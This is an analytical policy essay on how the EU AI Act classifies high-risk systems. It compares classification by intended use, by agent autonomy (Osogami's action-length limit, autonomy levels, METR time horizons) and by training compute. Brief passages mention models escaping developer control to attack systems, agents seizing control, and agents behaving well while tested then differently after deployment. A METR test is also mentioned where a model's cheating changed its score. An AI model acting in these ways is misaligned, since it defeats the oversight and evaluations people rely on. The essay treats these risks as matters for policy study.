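Providers have some time before the dispute affects them. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act also exempts older systems until their providers significantly change the design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Chatbot providers update their products so often that this exemption will probably protect few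 of them for long.

The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one such standard, on quality management, by October 2026. National authorities and the arrangements for checking compliance were also late. The Commission's guidelines, due on 2 February 2026, were late too. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* says this lag helped speed the Omnibus through. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

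Classification by use is slow to put into practice partly because technical standards have to account for differences between uses. Accuracy, for example, means something different for an exam-marking system than for one that controls a water supply. Counting the FLOP in a training run doesn't require separate standards for each use, but the count only determines which models the duties apply to, not how to meet them. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models and was relying on the code of practice instead.

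### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer receives 300 applications for a manager's job in January 2028. It gives them to a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten.

Selecting job applicants is a listed use. The exemption doesn't apply, because the chatbot profiles applicants by scoring them. A manager interviews all ten and chooses freely among them, but this makes no difference because the other 290 have already been rejected. Responsibility depends on what the chatbot's provider told its customers.

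If the provider had consistently excluded hiring decisions from the chatbot's purpose, the chatbot was not high-risk when the retailer bought it. By giving it that new purpose, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), although it has never trained a model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the same warning to organisations that build their own agent to sift CVs. Before using the chatbot for hiring decisions, the retailer has to meet the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and an assessment showing that the system complies with the Act.

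If the provider had instead advertised the chatbot for every business task and given recruitment as an example, paragraph 12 of the draft would make the chatbot high-risk from the start. The provider would then owe those duties, and should have met them before putting the chatbot on the market. The retailer would be a deployer with lighter duties, such as telling applicants about the AI and assigning someone competent to oversee it.

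Often there is a third company between the model's developer and the retailer. If a software firm builds a recruitment product on the same language model and sells it to the retailer, the software firm is the provider of the high-risk system. The developer still has the duties that apply to general-purpose models, plus those for systemic-risk models if its model is in that class.

A public hospital that used the recruitment product would also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before starting to use it. Article 27 requires this of public bodies and some private deployers, likewise from 2 December 2027. An ordinary retailer would not need such an assessment for hiring. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

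In December 2026, a retailer doing the same thing would have none of these high-risk duties, although data protection and discrimination law already apply. It is also unclear what happens if a store manager uses a chatbot to rank applicants without telling head office. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when this kind of use changes a system's intended purpose.

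### Dangers that need no listed use

None of the eight areas covers someone who asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more infectious. The risk comes from what the model can help a malicious user do, and no provider lists biological weapons among its product's purposes. A law based on intended purpose therefore does not apply until the provider markets the system for one of the listed uses, and even then it directs the provider's attention to that use.

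Cyberattacks raise the same problem, and loss of control makes it worse, because when a system acts against its developer's wishes, neither the developer nor the customer has chosen the harmful use. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the latest models have dangerous cyberattack capabilities and that AI systems attacked European computer systems in incidents where their developers lost control. The letter comes from campaigners for strict enforcement, but the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents.

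Article 7 of the Act lets the Commission add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas. An entry for "cyberattacks" would also cover no providers as long as the test is what the provider intends. Lawmakers could replace intention with foreseeable use, as they did for the ban on fake nude images. That would work, but officials would have to assess what the system can do and how good its safeguards are, which are both questions about capability.

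Models that a company keeps in-house are also hard to regulate by use. The Act covers an employer that builds a hiring tool for itself, because hiring is a listed use even if the tool is never for sale. But a laboratory that uses its most capable model to write code and run experiments has no listed use to declare. If someone steals that model, or the laboratory loses control of it, people outside the company can be harmed even though the model never had a customer.

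Another reply is that criminal law and other rules already deal with weapons and hacking, so AI law should concentrate on decisions about people. Criminal law can punish an attacker afterwards, but it doesn't make a developer test for dangerous abilities or protect a model from theft. Dantas, who supports strict rules on use, accepts that they aren't enough on their own. He wants the EU to keep its systemic-risk class for what a model can do and apply both sets of rules together.

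### Duties on people who did not build the model

The retailer in the example has not seen the chatbot's training data, can't inspect the model, and may learn about an update only after the rankings have changed. Yet if the chatbot's provider has excluded hiring from its permitted uses, the retailer must meet all of a provider's duties.

The exclusion makes this worse because the wording that keeps a chatbot out of the high-risk class can also relieve its provider of the duty under Article 25(2) to help a customer who turns it into a high-risk system. The provider must normally cooperate with that customer and supply the necessary information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious retailer will conclude that it should buy a product made for recruitment, which may be what lawmakers wanted.

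There is a good case for giving the user of a system some responsibility. If a retailer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, only the retailer knows what the job involves, who applied and whether its managers follow the ranking blindly. A developer could test the chatbot for bias in general and still miss that it marks down applicants from one local school. But many tests would be the same for every employer, and it would be wasteful for each of them to repeat those tests.

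Suppose a full set of tests costs each employer €50,000. If the developer did the common part once for €2 million, each employer would need only €5,000 of local checks. With n employers, central testing is cheaper when:

2,000,000 + 5,000n < 50,000n

Having the developer do most of the testing lowers the total cost when 45 or more employers use the system. With 1,000 employers, the total falls from €50 million to €7 million. The few users of a rarely used system can sensibly test it themselves, but the most popular chatbots have far more than 45 business customers, so it makes sense for their developers to do most of the testing.

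The Act helps some information reach the companies that need it. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, and suppliers to high-risk systems must agree in writing how they will help. Meyers and colleagues find larger gaps once a product is on the market. A developer whose model is below the systemic-risk class has no specific duty to monitor it or report serious incidents. Developers of systemic-risk models must report to the authorities, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to warn other companies that use the same model. If one employer discovered that a chatbot had begun rejecting older applicants after an update, other employers could keep using it without knowing.

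Meyers and colleagues would close this gap by giving every company in the chain a general duty to share what the others need to prevent harm, and by creating a shared system for reporting incidents. They would still let the law give one company the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, so that companies don't repeat each other's checks.

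## The case for classifying by autonomy

Classification by use depends on what people intend to do with an AI system, so it can miss a system that does something nobody intended. Autonomy, the extent to which a system decides and acts without human approval, is more closely connected with that danger, because the longer a system works without approval, the fewer chances people have to catch a mistake before it does damage.

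### Decisions without review, actions without approval

"Autonomy" has two meanings in debates about AI law. It can mean how far a system makes decisions about people without human review. A bank's formula that refuses loans without an employee checking them is highly autonomous in this sense, even though it does only one calculation per customer. Autonomy can also mean how long an agent can act before it needs a person's approval. A coding agent that rewrites 400 files overnight is highly autonomous in this second sense, even if it never decides anything about a person.

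Classifying AI by its autonomy over decisions about people works best as a refinement of classifying it by use, because a regulator first has to know which decisions matter. EU law takes this approach in the Article 6(3) exemption and the duty of human oversight. Human review can also be weaker than it seems, as when the retailer's manager met only the ten applicants the chatbot had picked.

How long an agent acts alone is a separate indicator, and a law could apply it to any agent, whatever its purpose.

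### Osogami's argument

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, wants regulators to limit how many actions an agent may take in a row. He thinks agents could cause human extinction or other irreversible catastrophes if they planned much further ahead than people can. Such an agent might seize control of its surroundings because control helps with almost any goal. He considers training compute a poor guide to this danger because much of an agent's planning ability comes from inference compute.

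He reasons that an agent affects the world only through its actions, such as writing a document, searching the web or sending a command to another program. Its design and training matter for safety only because they influence those actions, so he would regulate the actions directly. Developers can leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

That leaves actions whose safety depends on the circumstances. Paying an invoice is normally harmless, but not if the agent has just replaced the supplier's bank details with someone else's. Researchers usually study such problems with a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state of the world and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state:

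p(next state | current state, action)

Developers can mark certain states as unsafe and keep the agent away from them. This works in small simulated worlds where the agent can see everything. But an agent on the internet sees only a tiny part of the world, and nobody knows which features would signal a coming global catastrophe.

The actions are much easier to observe, because the developer knows which ones the agent may take and the agent can record them. Osogami therefore proposes to judge a sequence of actions without reference to its starting state. The sequence has to be safe from any state that would normally occur if the agent weren't there. He admits that this may look too cautious. In some mathematical models the starting state matters less and less over time, but he concedes that the real world rarely behaves like that.

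### The T − 1 rule

Osogami calls a sequence "acceptable" if it carries a low existential risk and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. In its simplest form, his rule is:

If there is strong evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, then sequences of T actions are acceptable.

The agent may then take T actions in a row before a person has to step in. If experience shows that sequences of T actions are strongly acceptable too, the limit rises to T + 1.

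He compares this with compute thresholds. If models trained with 10^24 FLOP have proved very safe, a regulator may accept models trained with 10^25. Both cases rely on the idea that something close to a very safe thing is probably safe. An appendix to his paper puts this mathematically. Let g(z) be the unknown danger of z, which can be a training run, an agent or a sequence of actions, and let z be acceptable when g(z) is zero or less. Suppose also that the danger of two things never differs by more than the distance d between them. If a known case z₀ has a safety margin of ε, so that g(z₀) ≤ −ε, and z is no further than ε from it, then:

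g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

The algebra is sound, but its practical value depends on how the regulator measures distance. Osogami measures distance in compute as the difference in powers of ten, so one step multiplies the total by ten. The distance between action sequences is the difference in their lengths, so one step adds a single action.

The rule for sequences also depends on two assumptions: that no single action can cause a catastrophe when the agent starts from a very safe state, and that a very safe sequence leaves the world in a very safe state. Osogami accepts that only empirical studies can show whether these assumptions hold.

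To put the rule into practice, he suggests that developers or deployers file three things with a regulator:

1. The action space, which is a description of every action the agent may take on its own.
2. The autonomy limit, which is the longest sequence it may carry out before a person intervenes, with an explanation of how the company counts the actions.
3. The safety evidence, which includes test results and the record of the agent's behaviour over shorter sequences.

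The regulator would then decide whether the company may deploy the agent. Limits would vary by type of agent. An agent that controls physical equipment, for example, might have a much lower limit than one that produces text and pictures.

This is closer to a licence than to designation as the EU practises it, since every advanced agent would need a limit. A legislature could turn it into a designation test by applying stricter duties to agents whose limit exceeds some number of actions. Such a test would cover a small distilled model that falls below a compute threshold, if somebody had built it into an agent with a high limit.

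The number of actions a system takes on its own matters even when the stakes are lower than extinction, because the risk of a serious mistake grows with each one. If each action had a 1-in-1,000 chance of such a mistake and nobody corrected any, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 100 actions and 63% over 1,000.

### From 100 actions to 10,000

Raising an agent's limit from 100 actions to 10,000 one action at a time takes 9,900 extensions, or 27 years at one a day. Raising it by 10% each time would take 49 extensions, and multiplying it by ten each time, as in the comparison with compute, would take two. Osogami replies that his approach will slow the growth of autonomy and that this is intentional. But his framework doesn't require steps of one action. Governments, advised by scientists, would choose how to measure distance and how large each step should be. Larger steps would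 reach 10,000 sooner but rely on evidence from agents that are less like the new one.

Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder. If n independent runs all end safely, a regulator can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster per run is below about 3/n. Showing that the chance is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million safe runs at each length. If the disaster were extinction and people ran such agents millions of times, even a one-in-a-million chance per run would be far too high.

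Osogami himself notes that an advanced agent might recognise that it is being tested, or behave well until a date by which its developer will have deployed it. A perfect record over 999 actions doesn't rule out either possibility. This is a more serious problem for his rule than the slow pace, because the rule relies mainly on the record of shorter sequences to justify allowing longer ones.

### What counts as an action

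The developer also decides what to count. Osogami would let it ignore steps with negligible outside effects, such as producing one word of a plan, and count only those that change something, such as commands to other programs. But if an agent writes and runs a program that deletes 5,000 files, that could count as one action or 5,000, depending on the developer's definition.

He replies that developers will define actions in a way that lets their agents do useful work, and that a regulator would review the definition. The first point is not reassuring, since a developer that wants a useful agent has every reason to pack as much as possible into one action. He gives a better answer elsewhere in the paper, which is that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each action is safe. Taken literally, that would rule out agents that are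 allowed to run any code they write, including some of the most popular coding tools. It would probably restrict agents far more than the limit on length would.

If 100 agents each take 100 actions and pass on their results, together they have taken 10,000 actions, though none has exceeded a limit of 100. Osogami would count the joint work as a single "action graph" and apply the same rule to its size. A program that coordinates the agents can keep the count, and independent agents could report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents that build on each other's work by chance.

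He also concedes that a long sequence of actions isn't necessarily more dangerous than a short one. Stealing money might take three actions (finding a password, logging in and making a transfer), while a thermostat can run harmlessly for years. He replies that longer sequences give an agent more ways to do harm. With 20 possible actions, there are 400 sequences of two actions and 8,000 of three, and each further action multiplies the number by 20. That explains why a limit might reduce risk overall, but it gives no reason to think an agent with a limit of 2,000 actions is more dangerous than one with a limit of 1,000.

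The limit would do little to reduce some of the dangers that led lawmakers to adopt compute thresholds. A chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen more infectious may have taken only one action, and the person asking carries out the remaining steps.

Osogami presents the rule as a baseline for further research and keeps training compute as one part of a wider system. He accepts that malicious users will get around the rule, and would rely on legal penalties to deter them. For everyone else, he suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. That is an odd choice for an agent that people don't trust, and it would be safer for separate software, outside the agent's control, to count the actions and shut it down.

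### Levels of autonomy

Counting actions treats every human approval alike, whether the person studied the agent's work for an hour or clicked a button without reading it. Other researchers describe the human's part in more detail. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name five levels after the user's role:

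| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with nothing but an emergency off-switch |

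The same agent, with the same model and tools, can operate at any of the five levels of autonomy. For example, a user might ask it for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 2, she edits the agent's plan and does some of the analysis herself. At level 4, she provides a password when the agent needs one and confirms the report's format. At level 5, she just receives the report. The developer chooses the level, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy and a weak one can have a lot.

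Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" based on these levels. A government agency, non-profit or company would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. If the developer changed any of these, it would have to renew the certificate. This avoids the problem of counting actions, but an agent's level may reveal little about how dangerous it is. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, if a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent can do the same once somebody clicks "approve", the two pose similar risks.

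In the test for assigning an autonomy level, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a user then gives it more and more help until it succeeds. An agent that needs a lot of help gets a low level. But an agent can need help because its developer made it ask for approval or because it isn't very good. An incompetent agent that never asks for approval before acting could therefore receive a reassuringly low level.

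Companies have begun to borrow such scales. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. A law that did the same would have to specify which scale it used, because the same term can mean different things on different scales. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, an earlier scale puts "AI as a consultant" at level 2, where the AI helps only when a person calls on it. On the scale used by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge.

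Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat autonomy as only one of four properties. They adapt their six levels from the scale for self-driving cars, running from 0, where the system does only what a person dictates, to 5, where it does everything without oversight. The second property, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. An agent in a simulation scores lower than one with the same degree of control over physical equipment. The others are the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue and its generality, or the range of tasks it can do. They illustrate the method with four older systems, each scored from 0 to 5:

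| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, so a regulator that looked only at autonomy would treat them alike. But the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game, while Claude could operate a computer. The fuller profile distinguishes them but requires three more judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their scale for efficacy needs further refinement.

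### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measurements of what agents can do unaided come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" expresses the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

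p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the agent succeeds half the time.

A horizon of ten hours refers to tasks that would take a person ten hours. The agent usually finishes them several times faster, so it doesn't work alone for that long. METR's figures therefore measure capability, or how much a person could delegate to an agent, rather than how much people actually delegate.

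The latest results are from November 2026, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. If a law set a limit at twice the current horizon, models would reach it in less than four months at that rate.

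Progress is less clear on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

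A regulator would need a reliable figure for each model, and the method is weakest at providing one. METR's June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In March, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for an older model with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the tests then contained few very long tasks, and that the times humans would need for those were often guesses. METR has since added longer tasks.

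The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, which is what designation depends on.

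Equal multiples of time don't represent equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### How long people let agents work

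Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few studies with large amounts of data on how much freedom agents have in practice. The company analysed sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and 998,481 "tool calls" by other companies' agents that use its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and no person read it.

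Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. But the longest stretches of work were growing fast. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

People also changed how they supervised the agent as they got used to it. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. It argues that a law requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

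Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The figures suggest that counting approvals is a poor way to measure oversight, but they don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm. Code is also relatively easy to check, because people can run it. Users may find it much harder to notice an agent's mistakes in a legal or medical task.

Among the tool calls from other companies' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a person when they did not, so the true share is probably below 73%. People appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

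Claude also scored groups of similar actions for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulations, but the results support Osogami's concession that freedom from supervision isn't a direct measure of danger.

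### Model, product or settings

Anthropic calls the autonomy of an agent "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product, and its data show the influence of all three. The model stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The product requires approval for each action unless the user changes the settings, and many users do. The longest working times also grew steadily, with no jump when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that autonomy doesn't depend on the model alone.

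A regulator can't determine a model's autonomy when its developer finishes training it. The regulator can give the model tools and test what it can do unsupervised, which is how autonomy fits among the Annex XIII criteria for systemic-risk models. But that is a capability evaluation, with the same weaknesses as any other. The result would be the same whether customers later used the model in a chatbot or in an agent that runs all night.

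User settings are also a poor basis for designation. An employee can switch off approvals for an agent in seconds, while the documentation and testing that EU law requires for a high-risk system take months. A law could sensibly attach lighter duties to this change, such as logging the agent's actions and having someone ready to stop it.

The product is the most practical thing to classify. Its provider sets the most autonomy a user can give it, and can document that limit before selling it. But any coding agent that lets users turn off approvals would be in the top class, even if most customers never turned them off. That class would be so large that regulators would need another criterion to find the dangerous agents, probably what kinds of action an agent can take and where.

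The model's developer would also find it difficult to enforce a limit on the number of actions. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to tell which requests from a customer belong to the same agent session, so it can't count how many actions that customer's agent has taken in a row. The customer can, so it would have to keep the count. If the model's parameters are freely available, its developer may not know that somebody has built an agent with it.

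These obstacles are smallest when a developer runs its own agents. If a laboratory lets its most capable model write code and carry out experiments overnight, it controls the model, the product and the settings, and can record every action. Classification by use does not cover that work, but a rule on autonomy could apply as soon as it begins.

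## Does training compute still predict capability and risk?

The less reliably training compute predicts capability and risk, the more a regulator needs rival indicators. A compute threshold assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are riskier. Researchers have studied the first assumption closely, though mostly on outdated models, and know much less about the second.

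### What scaling laws establish

The scaling laws described earlier each apply to a single training recipe, because researchers keep the model's design, type of data and training method fixed while they vary the scale. One widely used version predicts loss from the model's size and the amount of data separately:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and researchers fit the other constants to experimental results. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer can use the same compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more, and the formula gives a different loss for each choice. So even within one recipe, compute alone doesn't determine the loss. The law also can't predict how recipes compare or which abilities come with a given loss.

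To find out how well compute predicts ability across recipes, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute, C, with its score on the question set MMLU-Pro. With the score written as a fraction y, corrected for lucky guesses, their equation is:

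ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The last three terms capture progress shared by the whole field, the skill of a particular company, and features specific to one model. By this equation, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

Compute accounted for about a third of the differences in score among all the models, and 45% among those from major developers. Individual models also varied widely in efficiency, even within a single company, where a model near the bottom of the efficiency range would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one near the top. That gap is larger than the one between the European and Californian thresholds.

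Compute mattered more to progress among the best models. The best model in the early part of the data was Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last part was GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 88% of GPT-4.5's performance to scale. The comparison rests on two models, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outsider's estimate. Even if it were ten times too high, scale would still be the largest cause of the improvement according to the equation.

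The more serious limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the study added ten reasoning models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor.

### Hooker's critique

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds. As Erben and colleagues summarise it, she argued that the link between compute and capability was becoming less predictable, because small models often beat larger ones, and that thresholds did not account for better data and optimisation techniques. She saw no clear scientific reason for either 10^25 or 10^26, and expected a fixed number to become obsolete quickly.

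Much of this has held up. Pre-training is the main training run, on a huge body of text. Erben and colleagues, who defend thresholds, conceded in 2025 that the correlation between capabilities and pre-training compute "has weakened". They cite reasoning at the time of use, training data written by other models, and training in which a model learns from its own attempts. Developers also update their models so often that it is hard to say when an old model becomes a new one.

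Their reply to Hooker is partly legal. The European Commission can decide to designate a dangerous small model as posing systemic risk, so the compute threshold only has to cover the leading models. This argument depends on a power the Commission appears not to have used yet.

The strongest version of Hooker's argument, that compute is too unpredictable to be useful, has held up less well. Mertens and colleagues found that scale was still driving progress among the most capable models well after she wrote. But developers now have more ways besides scale to improve a model's capabilities.

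### The same ability for less compute

Algorithmic efficiency improves when better methods or data let a developer reach the same ability with less training compute. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a task that needs a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years:

10^25 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

For some time, the usual estimate was that algorithmic progress brought a threefold gain a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three sources that put the gain at three- to fourfold a year. The figures from Mertens and colleagues imply a gain of about 3.4-fold a year, although in their regression all of it occurs in the first half of the period they studied.

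More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about ninefold a year among the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It tracks the model that needed the least training compute to reach each level of ability.

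| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years for a task that needs 10^25 today | Time for a task that needs 10^26 to need only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end for Epoch AI) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold (high end for Epoch AI) | 4.0 × 10^21 | 7 months |

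If the training compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth each year, an ability that now requires compute exactly at the EU's systemic-risk threshold would, in two years, be within reach of a model that barely counts as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. If the compute needed only halves each year, the threshold would stay useful much longer. A regulator can't tell from these numbers how often to revise it.

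The estimates vary so much because few developers publish their training compute and because benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a trend for long. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI finds its own tenfold figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so the figure would imply that efficiency rose about a millionfold between two models with fairly similar designs. Better training data may explain much of that gain.

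Controlled experiments would narrow the range. A laboratory could train models with the methods and data of 2024, train others with those of 2026, and compare them at several sizes. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators should fund "ablation studies", in which researchers remove one improvement at a time, because these cost too much for most outsiders. At the 2024 rental prices used earlier, each run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.3 million.

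### DeepSeek-V3 and learning from other models

The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied the best-known example of a strong model below the line in December 2024, a few months after the EU AI Act entered into force. Its DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

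6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set by the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and less than a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier. Yet DeepSeek reported that, in its own tests, V3 beat every other openly released model on several measures of knowledge and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time. V3 is far behind the best models of 2026, but a model can trail the best and still have abilities that worried lawmakers when they chose the threshold.

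The total of 3.3 × 10^24 covers only the main training run. DeepSeek also trained V3 to reason using the output of an R1 model built for long reasoning. Training on another model's output can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The article also reports that Microsoft used GPT-4o to generate much of the training data for its small phi-4 model, and that generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

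Some of a student model's apparent efficiency therefore comes from the teacher model's compute, which researchers leave out when they compare models only by the compute used in each model's training run. Counting the teacher's compute would make the link between compute and capability look stronger, but it wouldn't help a regulator much. One large teacher can train hundreds of small students, and the regulator would have to decide whether all of them belong in the stricter class.

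Epoch AI notes that distillation makes an existing level of ability cheaper to reach but doesn't let a developer go beyond what its own largest training runs can achieve. Somebody has to train the expensive teacher model first. To measure how much of a student model's ability comes from its teacher, a developer could train the student twice with the same compute, once on the teacher's outputs and once on ordinary text.

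### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers have long used this method to make chatbots polite and helpful. Since 2024 they have also used it to teach models to reason, and small amounts of compute have brought large gains.

OpenAI's o1, in its most thorough setting, scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used less than 10% as much compute for the extra training as for pre-training, though OpenAI has confirmed neither point. The evidence from DeepSeek is firmer. Its R1-Zero model improved from about 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute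 as pre-training.

A compute threshold counts every operation equally, even though teaching a model to reason can improve it more per operation than pre-training does. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and 9 × 10^23 on teaching the model to reason. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold, but the model may be much better at mathematics and programming than one that exceeds the threshold with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training alone.

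The effect also shows up in the overall pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by improvement two to three times as fast as before. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. Developers also began using much more computation per answer in the same few months, so these results can't separate the two causes.

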